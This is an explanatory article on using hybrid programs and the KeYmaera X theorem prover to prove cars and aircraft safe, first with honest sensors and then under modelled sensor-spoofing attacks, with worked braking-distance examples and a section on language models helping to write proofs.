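# Proving self-driving cars and aircraft safe against sensor spoofing with hybrid programs and KeYmaera X

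## Sensor spoofing, hybrid programs and the KeYmaera X prover

Sensor spoofing is an attack in which someone makes a sensor report a false value. Automated cars and aircraft are vulnerable to it because their control programs use sensor readings to compute commands. The readings may come from a lidar (a laser range-finder), a GPS receiver or a gyroscope, and the commands move a brake, a steering rack or a control surface. The vehicle moves, the sensors measure again, and the loop repeats many times a second. Hybrid programs are a mathematical notation for describing such a control program together with the physics of the vehicle. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, which is software that checks mathematical proofs, for statements about hybrid programs. Researchers have used the two to work out how a false reading can and cannot affect a vehicle.

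### Why a false reading is dangerous

A car that travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. An obstacle stands 45 m ahead, but for half a second an attacker makes the lidar report 90 m. The control program has no bug, and it keeps the speed up because that would be safe with 90 m of clear road. When the attack ends and accurate readings return, 35 m remain, and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s even under full braking.

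*Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) lists several attacks of this general kind. Cao and colleagues shone a laser into an autonomous vehicle's lidar to manipulate its distance measurements, Humphreys and colleagues showed how false GPS signals could pull a yacht's autopilot off course, and Davidson and colleagues hijacked unmanned aircraft through GPS.

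Jamming, unlike spoofing, stops a sensor from reporting. For example, a strong radio signal can drown out GPS signals, so the receiver loses its position. Software can detect the missing value, and designers can prepare a response, such as slowing down. An ordinary fault may silence a sensor or produce a wrong number, but nobody chose that number. Engineers can estimate how often a component fails and add a second sensor, reasonably assuming that two will rarely fail in the same way at the same time. Neither defence works well against spoofing, because the false reading arrives on time and in the right format, and the attacker chooses its size and timing, possibly for several sensors at once.

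The mathematics does not include the attacker's intention, though. If a model allows a reading to take any value, it covers a false reading of 90 m whether an attacker or a broken lidar produced it. A proof against arbitrary readings is therefore also a proof against sensor faults, although a weaker proof is usually enough for a designer concerned only with faults.

Road testing gives little protection against sensor spoofing. Xiang and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kalra and colleagues, which concluded that a self-driving fleet would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to establish its reliability by testing alone. That would take tens or hundreds of years, depending on the size of the fleet. Those figures are for ordinary driving, and test miles can at best show that a dangerous combination of speed, distance and sensor reading is rare there,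 which doesn't protect against an attacker who can cause it deliberately.

A proof about a model covers every starting state that meets the stated assumptions and every sequence of readings and decisions that the model allows. It covers these infinitely many cases without sampling. However, it establishes the conclusion only for the model. Whether the conclusion also holds for the car is a separate question, discussed at the end of this section.

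### The language of hybrid programs

Software that controls a physical machine changes its variables in jumps, while the machine moves continuously. Mathematicians call the combination a hybrid system. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) represents such systems in a small programming language whose statements include differential equations. In the examples below, `d` is the distance to an obstacle, `v` the speed, `a` the acceleration and `t` a clock. `A` and `B` are the car's maximum acceleration and braking.

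| Construct | Vehicle example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment, `x := e` | `a := -B` | The controller commands full braking. |
| Arbitrary assignment, `x := *` | `v := *` | The speed becomes any real number whatever. |
| Test, `?Q` | `?d > 50` | The run continues only if the obstacle is more than 50 m away. |
| Choice, `α ∪ β` | `a := A ∪ a := -B` | The car accelerates or brakes, and the model leaves open which. |
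| Sequence, `α; β` | `a := -B; t := 0` | The car brakes, then the clock restarts. |
| Repetition, `α*` | `(a := -B; t := 0)*` | The same two steps happen any number of times, including none. |
| Differential equation with domain, `x' = f(x) & Q` | `d' = -v, v' = a & v ≥ 0` | The distance shrinks at the current speed, the speed changes at rate `a`, and the motion ends at the latest when the car stands still. |

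The constructs `∪`, `*` and `:= *` are nondeterministic, meaning the model allows several continuations and a proof must cover all of them. Platzer gives two reasons for modeling systems this way. First, nobody knows exactly when the car in front will brake. Second, even when engineers know their own controller in detail, a vaguer model ("it accelerates or it brakes") is easier to reason about, and a proof for it holds for every controller that chooses between those options, whatever rule it uses.

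A test takes no time and changes no variable. If its condition is false, that run is discarded. Combining a test with arbitrary assignment gives a very common idiom, which is to pick any value and then discard the unsuitable ones. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) uses this idiom throughout its models. The program `a := *; ?(-B ≤ a ∧ a ≤ A)` stands for any acceleration within the car's limits, whatever formula the real controller uses to compute it (`∧` means "and"). The same idiom can describe a sensor reading that an attacker controls.

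Most vehicle models have the shape `(ctrl; plant)*`, where `ctrl` contains the discrete decisions, `plant` contains the differential equations for the physics, and the star repeats the pair any number of times. A differential equation may run for as long as its domain permits, so the car could drive for an hour between two decisions. Modellers prevent this with a clock `t`. The controller sets `t := 0`, and the plant includes `t' = 1` with `t ≤ ε` in its domain. The control period ε is the longest time allowed between two decisions. In Autoware, an open-source platform for autonomous driving, the corresponding parameter defaults to 0.03 seconds, according to Ishii.

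### Safety as a formula

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is the logic in which one makes claims about hybrid programs. Its central expression is `[α]P`, which means that `P` is true after every possible run of the program `α`. A safety claim then has the form

`precondition → [program] postcondition`

where the arrow means "implies". If the precondition holds at the start, the postcondition holds after all runs. Because a differential equation may stop at any moment, every instant of the journey is the end of some run, and so "after all runs" amounts to "at all times". The companion expression `⟨α⟩P` means that at least one run ends with `P` true. Ishii uses it for the claim that a car can reach its next waypoint.

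Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *KeYmaera X*, introduced the prover to an audience of logicians with a one-line theorem about a car:

`v ≥ 0 ∧ A > 0 ∧ B > 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*] v ≥ 0`

`ctrl` is the choice between `a := A` and `a := -B`, and `plant` lets the position `x` change at rate `v` and the speed `v` at rate `a`, within the domain `v ≥ 0`. The theorem means that a car that is not rolling backwards at the start never will, whatever sequence of full throttle and full braking it goes through. It illustrates the notation but proves almost nothing, since the domain already contains `v ≥ 0` and no run can leave it. This constraint is physically reasonable, because brakes bring a car to a halt and do not push it into reverse. But if a modeller wrote `d > 0` into the domain of a collision model, where `d` is the distance to the obstacle, the prover would accept "the car never hits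 the obstacle" even for a car with no brakes, because time in that model stops just before the crash.

A misplaced test causes a similar problem. If the controller may accelerate only when there is room, and the modeller forgets to give it a braking alternative, then no run of the model continues once there is no room left, and the safety theorem becomes easy to prove but worthless. Someone reading a verified model should check its tests and domains before the proof.

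The precondition matters just as much. Platzer's teaching example claims that a bouncing ball starting at height `H` stays between the ground and `H`. This seemingly obvious claim is false as stated, because the formula doesn't rule out a ball thrown upwards. His corrected version assumes zero initial speed and positive gravity, and fixes the damping coefficient at 1. A vehicle proof reveals assumptions about braking power or starting distance in the same way.

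### A small proof from start to finish

Ishii gives a toy system that is short enough to prove by hand. One can picture it as a drone that circles a beacon, with `x` and `y` as its position relative to the beacon:

`x = 1 ∧ y = 0 → [(u := *; ?u ≤ 0; {x' = ux + y, y' = -x + uy})*] x² + y² ≤ 1`

In every cycle the controller picks a `u` that is zero or negative. With `u = 0` the drone stays at the same distance from the beacon, and with a negative `u` it spirals inwards. The claim is that the drone never leaves the circle of radius 1.

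The first obstacle is the star, which stands for any number of control cycles. The proof handles it with a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves. The condition `x² + y² ≤ 1` works. It holds at the start because 1 + 0 ≤ 1, and it is identical to the postcondition, so the proof only has to show that every cycle preserves it. This step must begin from an arbitrary state that satisfies the invariant, and can no longer use the fact that the drone started at (1, 0).

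Next, the axioms of dL split the cycle into steps that can be handled separately, starting with an axiom that turns `[α; β]P` into `[α][β]P`. The arbitrary assignment becomes "for every real number `u`". The test becomes an assumption, because `[?Q]P` is equivalent to `Q → P`. The remaining claim is that, for every `u ≤ 0`, the drone stays inside the circle as it follows the differential equation.

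One could try to solve the equation, but the solution contains exponentials and sines, which are awkward for automatic arithmetic. A differential invariant avoids the solution altogether. It is enough that the condition holds at the beginning of the motion and that the direction of motion never works against it. The rate of change of `x² + y²` is

`2x(ux + y) + 2y(-x + uy) = 2u(x² + y²)`

and this is never positive when `u ≤ 0`. So the distance from the beacon cannot grow. What is left is a statement about real numbers with no program in it, namely that `u ≤ 0` implies `2u(x² + y²) ≤ 0` for all `x`, `y` and `u`. A solver for real arithmetic can confirm that mechanically.

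If the test `?u ≤ 0` is deleted, the proof fails at the final inequality. The steps for the loop and the differential equation still work, but the inequality is false for `u = 1`, and the drone does spiral outwards.

### What KeYmaera X does and what it leaves to others

KeYmaera X carries out proofs of this kind for much larger models. Its design is a response to experience with earlier provers. *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2020) describes how the original KeYmaera, released in 2007, let its developers add proof rules in a convenient notation and then automatically applied those rules in more general settings than they had written down. This was useful for simple rules, but doing it with the loop rule would have made the prover unsound, meaning that it could accept a false theorem. If the assumption "the car is at rest"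 carried over from the start of the proof into the step that covers an arbitrary cycle, the user would have checked only the first cycle, but the prover would certify all of them.

The soundness of KeYmaera X depends only on a small core, about 2,000 lines of code according to the project's site. The core contains a list of axioms, written as concrete formulas, and a single mechanism, uniform substitution, for filling in their placeholders. Platzer developed the theory in *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2016). Earlier provers needed a separately programmed pattern for each rule, with its own side conditions, and each pattern could introduce a mistake.

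Proof search happens outside the core, in programs called tactics. The core checks every step a tactic proposes, so a faulty tactic can waste time but cannot get a false theorem accepted. This also makes it safe to add new methods. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, used KeYmaera X, with its core unchanged, to check results from fast numerical tools that enclose the solutions of a differential equation over a fixed time span. In the process they found soundness bugs in two existing implementations of such tools, which shows that a small independent checker is useful in practice.

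Besides the 2,000 lines, one must also trust an outside solver. Nearly every proof ends with a question about real numbers, like the inequality for the drone, and KeYmaera X passes that question to Z3, Mathematica or the Wolfram Engine. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls these procedures "trusted", which means that nobody rechecks their answers. A verified replacement is under development, but until it is ready, a bug in a large commercial algebra system could in principle lead KeYmaera X to accept a false theorem. I consider this a minor worry compared with the modelling errors above.

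Verification of hybrid systems is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. Mitsch and Platzer (2017), in *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE*, conclude that engineers need ways to contribute what they know about the design. The user writes the model and the property to prove, usually finds the loop invariant, and sometimes has to find invariants for the differential equations or guide the proof by hand.

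The 2026 competition results from Mitsch and colleagues, who include a developer of the prover, give an idea of how much help it needs:

| Benchmark set | Examples | Proved with full scripts | Proved with hints | Proved automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small design patterns | 61 | 60 | 49 | 50 |
| Nonlinear differential equations | 141 | 101 | 56 | 85 |
| Case studies (trains, aircraft, robots) | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

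The low middle figure for nonlinear equations is an artefact of a change to the command-line interface, which no longer falls back on full automation when a user's hint fails. The count was 96 the year before. The bottom row is the most relevant to vehicles. The prover completed five of the eight case studies without help and needed a script for the three with harder arithmetic. Because the set is very small and has not changed for years, the row is weak evidence of how the prover would perform on an unfamiliar vehicle.

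Platzer's group developed KeYmaera X at Carnegie Mellon University; Platzer is now at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The group first released the software publicly in April 2015 and gave the conference presentation with the one-line car theorem that August. KeYmaera X is open source. LS-Lab (2025), the group's release account, published version 5.1.2, a small set of bug fixes, in July 2025. The developers have since ported the code to Scala 3, a newer version of the language they wrote it in. Platzer lists ground robots, railway systems and the airborne collision avoidance system ACAS X among the prover's applications.

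### Where a finished proof stops

If the core has accepted every step and the solver made no mistake, the theorem is true of the model, but a real vehicle can still crash.

A proof that assumes braking at rate `B` does not cover a car on ice that cannot reach `B`. Mitsch (2018) points out in *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover* that any model, however detailed, deviates from reality, and that the guarantee applies only if the real system fits the model.

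The code may also differ from the model, and Ishii's work on Autoware shows how wide this gap can be. He first wrote a hybrid program close to the component that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration commands, leaving the details of both control laws as black boxes. Its trigonometric functions made proofs difficult, so he adapted a simpler model of a ground robot, in which curvature and acceleration may take any values that pass certain tests, and proved that model safe. To connect it to the software, he recorded Autoware in two simulators and checked whether the recorded values satisfied the model's constraints. The simulated vehicles reached their targets to within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. The proof covers all runs of the robot model, but he checked its link to Autoware only on the recorded runs. Runtime monitors, which check during operation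 whether a vehicle still behaves as its verified model allows, can narrow both gaps.

Spoofing makes the sensed value differ from the physical value. Xiang and colleagues observe that hybrid programs typically use one variable for both. The controller reads the same `v` that the differential equation changes, so the model cannot represent a false reading. They split `v` into `v_p`, the car's true speed, and `v_s`, the speed the controller reads, and add the assignment `v_s := v_p` at the start of each control cycle. This assignment makes explicit the single-variable model's assumption that the sensor is accurate. A monitor alone does not remove the assumption, because it compares the model with sensor measurements, and a spoofed sensor gives it the same false number.

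## Proving a car safe when its sensors tell the truth

One can blame a crash on a false reading only if the car would have been safe with true ones. The proof for honest sensors therefore comes first. It uses the single-variable model, without separate sensed values. Xiang and colleagues take their example from Platzer: a car on a straight road must stop before a stationary obstacle, and its controller can only accelerate at rate `A` or brake at rate `B`. With `d` for the distance and `v` for the speed, the hybrid program is

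```
accel ≡ ?guard; a := A
brake ≡ a := -B
ctrl  ≡ (accel ∪ brake); t := 0
plant ≡ d' = -v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε
```

and the safety claim is

`A ≥ 0 ∧ B ≥ 0 ∧ 2Bd > v² → [(ctrl; plant)*] d > 0`

The guard is the condition that must hold before the car may accelerate, and the designer has to find it. Braking has no guard, so the controller always has a permitted action. The assumption `B ≥ 0` allows `B` to be zero, but `2Bd > v²` is false in that case, so the precondition rules out a car without brakes.

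### From the stopping distance to the guard

A car that brakes at rate `B` from speed `v` stands still after `v/B` seconds. Integrating its speed over that time gives a stopping distance of `v²/2B`. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, a tutorial for the predecessor of KeYmaera X, derive this step by step from the differential equations. The car can still stop in time if `d > v²/2B`, or, without the fraction, if

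`2Bd > v²`

This is the loop invariant. The goal `d > 0` would not work in its place, because a car 1 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s satisfies `d > 0` but will hit the obstacle whatever the controller does. The condition `v ≥ 0` would not work either, because although every cycle preserves it, it implies nothing about the distance.

The invariant can also serve as the guard, so that the car may accelerate whenever `2Bd > v²`, if the controller reacts at the instant the remaining distance shrinks to the stopping distance. Quesel and colleagues prove a car of this kind safe, but they point out that it would need a sensor that measures position and speed continuously. A real controller takes measurements at intervals and has no new information about the car in between.

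With acceleration `A` = 2 m/s², braking `B` = 6 m/s² and a control period of 0.1 s, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 33.3 m to stop. If the obstacle is 33.4 m away, the invariant holds and the car accelerates. After 0.1 s, the car is travelling at 20.2 m/s and needs 34.0 m to stop, but the obstacle is only 31.4 m away.

So the guard has to look one control period ahead. After accelerating for a time `t`, the car has speed `v + At` and has covered `vt + At²/2`. The invariant must hold for the new values:

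`2B(d - vt - At²/2) > (v + At)²`

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

`2Bd > v² + (A + B)(At² + 2vt)`

The right-hand side grows with `t`, so the worst case is the longest time the model allows, which is `ε`. That gives the guard:

`2Bd > v² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2vε)`

For the car above, the right-hand side is 432.16, and dividing by `2B` = 12 gives 36.0 m. This includes the original stopping distance of 33.3 m, 2.0 m covered during the control period, and 0.7 m of extra braking distance from the higher speed.

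A designer who doesn't know the right condition in advance may find it through a failed proof. Quesel and colleagues try this with a car that has to halt at a stop sign. They remove the loop, let the car accelerate freely, and attempt the proof. KeYmaera can't prove a few of the resulting formulas. All but one contradict the starting assumptions, and the remaining one is a rearrangement of `2Bd ≥ v²`. The prover also generates a counterexample, in which a car 23 m before the sign at 986 m/s is 76 m past it a tenth of a second later. The speed is unrealistic because the model doesn't limit it to what cars can reach.

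### The proof, step by step

Unlike the drone's invariant, the car's invariant differs from its goal, so the proof must also show that the invariant implies `d > 0`. The invariant holds at the start because the precondition contains `2Bd > v²`. It implies the goal because `v²` is never negative, so `Bd` must be positive, and since `B` isn't negative, `d` must be positive.

It remains to prove that each cycle preserves the invariant. Platzer gives an axiom for choices, by which `[α ∪ β]P` is equivalent to `[α]P ∧ [β]P`. The prover can therefore treat braking and accelerating separately, but both must be safe. The invariant requires the quantity `2Bd - v²`, called the margin below, to be positive.

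While the car brakes, the margin changes at the rate

`2B·(-v) - 2v·(-B) = 0`

Braking reduces both the remaining distance and the speed but leaves the margin unchanged, so if the margin is positive when braking starts, it stays positive throughout.

While the car accelerates, the margin changes at the rate `-2v(A + B)`, so it shrinks whenever the car moves, and a differential invariant like the drone's does not help here. But this differential equation, unlike the drone's, has a simple polynomial solution, and the prover can replace the motion with that solution for every possible duration `t`. At time `t` the margin has dropped by `(A + B)(At² + 2vt)`. The domain of the plant guarantees `t ≤ ε`, so the drop is at most `(A + B)(Aε² + 2vε)`, and the guard ensured that the margin was larger than that. The outside solver handles the remaining real arithmetic.

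Here is one run, for a car that starts 40 m from the obstacle and accelerates whenever it may:

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance the guard requires (m) | Permitted | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.00 | 20.0 | 36.01 | accelerate or brake | 80.00 |
| 0.1 | 37.99 | 20.2 | 36.71 | accelerate or brake | 47.84 |
| 0.2 | 35.96 | 20.4 | 37.41 | brake only | 15.36 |
| 3.6 | 1.28 | 0 | 0.01 | accelerate or brake | 15.36 |

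The car stops 1.28 m short of the obstacle. At a standstill the guard requires only about a centimetre of clearance, so the car may move closer, but it never touches the obstacle.

Quesel and colleagues extend the theorem to a controller that may choose any acceleration between `-B` and `A` when the guard holds. The guard stays the same because it already accounts for the worst case, which is full acceleration for a full period. A learned controller could therefore choose the acceleration, provided that something enforces the guard.

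### What slow reactions and weak brakes cost

The following distances, in metres, come from the same guard with `A` = 2 m/s² and `B` = 6 m/s²:

| Speed | Stopping distance | ε = 0.03 s | ε = 0.1 s | ε = 0.5 s | ε = 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8.3 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 15.3 | 23.0 |
| 20 m/s | 33.3 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| 30 m/s | 75.0 | 76.2 | 79.0 | 95.3 | 116.3 |

With Autoware's default period of 0.03 s, the car needs negligibly more than its stopping distance before it may accelerate, but with a period of 1 s at 20 m/s it needs nearly twice that distance. A realistic `ε` is longer than the period of the software loop, because it has to cover the delay until new sensor data arrive and the time the brakes need to respond.

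A fixed safety distance can't replace the formula because, as Quesel and colleagues warn, no constant is large enough for every case. In the table, at `ε` = 0.1 s, adding 3 m to the stopping distance is enough at 20 m/s but not at 30 m/s, where the guard adds 4 m. If a car travelling at 30 m/s starts just over 78 m from the obstacle, accelerates for one period and then brakes as hard as it can, it still hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s.

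The proof so far also assumes that the brakes deliver exactly `B`. Real braking depends on torque, the mass of the car, friction and air resistance, and a formula with all of these adds five variables to the model. The arithmetic solver's worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so Quesel and colleagues add just one, `b`, for the weakest braking the car can guarantee, and let the actual braking lie anywhere between `b` and `B`. The guard then uses `b` wherever it used `B`. If the car above can guarantee only 4 m/s² instead of 6, it needs 53.0 m instead of 36.0 m at 20 m/s. This adds more distance than slowing the controller from 0.1 s to 0.5 s. A further variant multiplies the effect of both engine and brakes by a disturbance factor to account for road conditions.

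All these variants add uncertainty about the car or the road, but the controller still receives the true `p` and `v` (the tutorial measures position instead of distance) every time it decides.

### From one obstacle to a highway

Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) used the same guard in a much larger proof. In *Adaptive Cruise Control*, they modelled cars that adjust their speed to the car ahead, and proved that the cars never collide on a straight highway with any number of cars and lanes.

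They began with two cars in one lane. The leader may accelerate or brake as it likes within its physical limits. The follower may always brake, with a strength somewhere between `b` and `B`. It may choose any other acceleration only if

`x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B`

where `x` is a position and the subscripts stand for follower and leader. The left-hand side is the place where the follower would stop if it accelerated for one period and then braked weakly. The right-hand side is the place where the leader would stop if it braked as hard as possible now. With `A` = 2, `b` = 4, `B` = 6 and `ε` = 0.1, two cars at 20 m/s need a gap of 19.7 m. If both cars were certain to brake at 6 m/s², 2.7 m would do. Almost the whole gap is there because nobody knows how well either car brakes.

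The follower's third option is to remain stopped when its speed is zero. The model needs this option because the domain `v ≥ 0` ends the motion of a stopped car that is still set to brake. Without the option, time in the model could not advance while the follower waited, and the proof would not cover what the leader did in the meantime.

Ordinary dL cannot model a lane with an unspecified number of cars, because each model has a fixed list of variables. Loos and colleagues used an extension, quantified differential dynamic logic, that allows statements about "every car `i`". They showed that if every car is at a safe distance from the one directly ahead, it is also at a safe distance from all the others ahead. Reaction delays along a column of braking cars don't add up to a crash at the back, because each car keeps enough room to stop whatever the car ahead of it does.

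A lane change is then a car appearing in one lane and later disappearing from another. A car may leave a lane at any time, but it may enter only where it is safely behind the car in front and safely ahead of the car behind. During the change it exists in both lanes. These rules prevent a conflict that Loos and colleagues describe. If cars merged by request, and two merged at once, one ahead of a third car and one behind it, the third car would be asked both to slow down and to speed up.

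Most of the reported manual work was in the two-car theorem. The technical-report version, *Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011), describes a KeYmaera proof that splits into fifteen cases according to whether each car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, and which rule permits it. In the most dangerous case, the leader brakes fully while the follower accelerates fully. For this case the researchers had to supply a lemma by hand, the step from `ε` to any shorter time `t` also used in the one-car proof. After that, they had to help the prover only a little with the arithmetic. An appendix gives the lane and highway proofs as written derivations. These use the two-car theorem as a component, so an engineer who changes the cruise controller has to redo only the two-car proof.

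*SPLAT! How to Avoid Bugs while Driving on the Highway*, a later summary of this research, calls the highway result the first mechanized verification of cruise control for an arbitrary number of cars. It lists scale and nonlinear motion among the remaining obstacles. Loos and Platzer also published a proof about intersections in 2011.

The highway theorem doesn't cover curves, and its assumptions about sensing are generous. Loos and colleagues assume that every car receives accurate updates within `ε` and can tell which car is directly ahead of it. They consider the second assumption reasonable if all cars broadcast their positions and lanes, and they leave sensor inaccuracy to future work. Later proofs for ground robots include both steering and a bounded sensor error. The follower's safety therefore depends on data about another vehicle, and the formula squares the leader's speed. If the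 follower received a speed of 30 m/s for a leader actually doing 20 m/s, it would overestimate the road available for stopping by almost 42 m.

Even without an attacker, designers must decide how long a car should wait for an update. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) studies this choice by combining the verified controller with a model of wireless communication. A longer timeout makes an update more likely to arrive in time, but the car must then accelerate more gently to remain provably safe.

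These proofs cover whole families of controllers, but a manufacturer needs a particular one. *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control* starts with an abstract model that covers a class of safe designs, then uses KeYmaera to prove that a specific controller stays within that class. It also uses a Simulink implementation to test how well the controller drives, which a safety proof does not address, since a controller that never moves the car would also be safe.

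### How much of the work a machine can do

In the cruise control proof, people supplied the invariant, the case distinctions and a lemma. For small models, the user has to supply only the invariant. Mitsch et al. (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Hybrid Systems Theorem Proving*, give a car-like example in which the user writes `@invariant(v>=0)` next to the loop and the command `auto` completes the proof.

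Finding invariants is also a bottleneck in verifying ordinary software, where researchers have turned to language models. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) combines models that reason at length with automatic solvers that check their proposals. *Quokka* (2025) adds that an invariant must be strong enough to prove the desired property, as well as correct. For the car, `v ≥ 0` is correct but too weak to prove safety, while `2Bd > v²` is strong enough. Neither paper deals with differential equations.

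*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to write proofs for KeYmaera X. GPT-5 first analyses the model to be proved safe, then writes a proof script, including any invariants, which KeYmaera X runs. If the script fails, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong and what to try next, then writes another. As with any other tactic, a wrong guess can't produce a false theorem.

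The method solved all five problems it was tried on, none of which KeYmaera X could prove automatically. The problem closest to a car is a train whose air-brake force changes over time and whose resistance depends nonlinearly on its speed. Two sets of four parallel runs each found a proof for the train, one in 44 minutes for $7.00 of model use and the other in 31 minutes for $5.20. A human expert had needed three days for another of the problems, the coolant system of a nuclear power plant. When the language model got the full list of its earlier attempts instead of summaries, it solved only two problems, and failed on the train.

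In a second experiment, Kabra and colleagues removed some of the starting assumptions and asked the system to find the conditions under which each control action is safe. For the car, they would leave the guard and the precondition blank. The system solved four of the five problems, with a spending limit of ten dollars per problem. The train problem took 41 minutes. This result is more interesting for vehicle design, because an engineer has to understand the physics to find the guard.

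The developers chose only five problems, and none involves a road vehicle. Still, GPT-5 is no longer a recent model, and the costs are already trivial compared with that of an expert's time, so I expect proof effort to become less of a reason not to verify a controller. A person still has to check that the formal model describes the intended car. In one variant of the second experiment, which omitted the initial planning step, the system produced a verified solution that differed from the one the user had described.

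## Writing the attack into the model

Before adding an attack to the one-obstacle car, Xiang and colleagues rewrite its model with separate physical values (`p`) and sensed values (`s`):

```
accel ≡ ?(2B·d_s > v_s² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2v_s·ε)); a := A
brake ≡ a := -B
ctrl  ≡ v_s := v_p; d_s := d_p; (accel ∪ brake); t := 0
plant ≡ d_p' = -v_p, v_p' = a, t' = 1 & v_p ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε
```

The precondition `2Bd_p > v_p²` and the postcondition `d_p > 0` use physical values, because a collision depends on the car's actual position. The guard must use only sensed values. If it contained even one `v_p`, the controller in the model would have access to the true speed, and an attack on the speed sensor would look less harmful than it is.

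With honest sensors, this program behaves exactly like the single-variable one. The controller uses its readings only in the guard, immediately after the two assignments set them to the physical values. While the car moves, `v_p` changes and `v_s` keeps its old value, but nothing uses `v_s` again until the next cycle updates it. The proof for honest sensors therefore carries over.

### An attack as an edit to the program

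Xiang and colleagues define an attack by the change it makes to the text of the program. Take a program `P` of the form `(ctrl; plant)*` and a set `S_A` of variables that `P` writes to, namely the readings an attacker may control. To get the attacked program, replace every assignment to a variable in `S_A` with an arbitrary assignment. If the attacker controls only the speed sensor, `S_A` is `{v_s}` and the controller becomes

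`ctrl' ≡ v_s := *; d_s := d_p; (accel ∪ brake); t := 0`

This is an unbounded sensor attack because `v_s` can now be any real number. The physics stays the same because the definition replaces only assignments, and the plant contains only differential equations. Even adding `v_p` to `S_A` would leave the program unchanged. A false reading can affect the motion only through the acceleration `a` that the controller chooses.

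The definition leaves out how the attacker produces the false value, whether with a laser, a radio transmitter or a magnet. The assignment is inside the loop, so the value can change in every cycle, and a safety proof has to hold for every possible sequence of values. Such a proof covers even an attacker who knows the car's exact position and has read the controller's source code. A crash in the model shows only that some sequence of readings leads to a collision, and someone beside the road with a laser might be unable to produce that sequence.

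The assignment `v_s := *` allows absurd values, such as a speed of -2 m/s, which real software would probably reject. A modeller can represent this check by adding a branch to the controller that brakes when the reading is negative. Putting the test `?v_s ≥ 0` directly after the assignment would instead discard every run with a negative reading, which assumes that the attacker never sends one.

### Attacks that have to stay small

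Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks*, call the unbounded definition too coarse and too strong, particularly for systems with an intrusion detector. A detector of this kind raises an alarm when readings look anomalous, so an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed has to keep the false value near the true one. Their alternative, which they first presented at a conference in 2023, gives each attacked sensor a maximum offset `o`. It replaces the honest assignment with

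`v_s := *; ?(v_p - o ≤ v_s ∧ v_s ≤ v_p + o)`

The test can use `v_p`, even though the controller cannot know it, because the line describes what the attacker can do and is not part of the car's software.

The true value always passes the test, so the model can always continue past the attack. A variant can easily lose this property. For example, a modeller who wants the attacker to always understate the speed by at least 1 m/s might write `?(0 ≤ v_s ∧ v_s ≤ v_p - 1)`. If the car is slower than 1 m/s, no value passes, so the run ends and the proof does not cover any collision that could have happened later.

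Because an attacked sensor may also report the true value, the attacked program includes every run of the program without the attack. Allowing a larger offset only adds runs. The 2024 paper uses this to prove that a stronger attack never makes a system safer. So a safety proof for offsets up to 2 m/s also covers those up to 1 m/s, and any crash possible with offsets up to 1 m/s is also possible under the unbounded attack.

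However, a detector may not enforce the limit `o`. That limit applies to a reading's distance from the true value, which the detector cannot access. The detector compares each reading with a prediction, often one based on earlier readings. If it predicts from the previous reading and allows a difference of 0.1 m/s, an attacker can add another 0.1 m/s in every cycle. After a hundred cycles, the reading is wrong by 10 m/s and no alarm has gone off. A designer who wants to use the bounded definition needs a detector that limits the accumulated error.

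### A crash from one false reading

As an example, the same paper sets `A = B = ε = 1` and lets the attacker shift the speed reading by up to 1 m/s. It concludes that the car is no longer safe but does not describe a crash. One follows from the guard by simple arithmetic. With these constants, the guard becomes

`d_s > v_s²/2 + 2v_s + 1`

A car is travelling at 10 m/s, 60 m from the obstacle. It needs 50 m to stop, so it satisfies the precondition. With a true reading the guard requires 71 m, which leaves braking as the only permitted action, and the car stops 10 m short of the obstacle. Now the speed sensor reports 9 m/s for one cycle. The guard requires only 59.5 m, and the car accelerates:

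| Time (s) | True distance (m) | True speed (m/s) | Speed reading (m/s) | Distance the guard requires (m) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10 | 9 | 59.5 | the car accelerates |
| 1 | 49.5 | 11 | 11 | 83.5 | the car starts to brake |
| 7.3 | 0 | 4.7 | | | the car hits the obstacle |

After one second the attack ends and the sensor reads correctly again, but the car now needs 60.5 m to stop and is only 49.5 m from the obstacle. It brakes as hard as it can and hits the obstacle at about 4.7 m/s.

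The crash doesn't depend on the sluggish acceleration and weak brakes that these constants describe. The car from the honest-sensor proof accelerates at 2 m/s², brakes at 6 m/s² and decides every 0.1 s. At 20 m/s, with the obstacle 33.4 m away, it can barely stop in time. If its speed sensor reports 19 m/s for a single cycle, the guard requires only 32.6 m, so the car accelerates for 0.1 s and hits the obstacle at 5.6 m/s.

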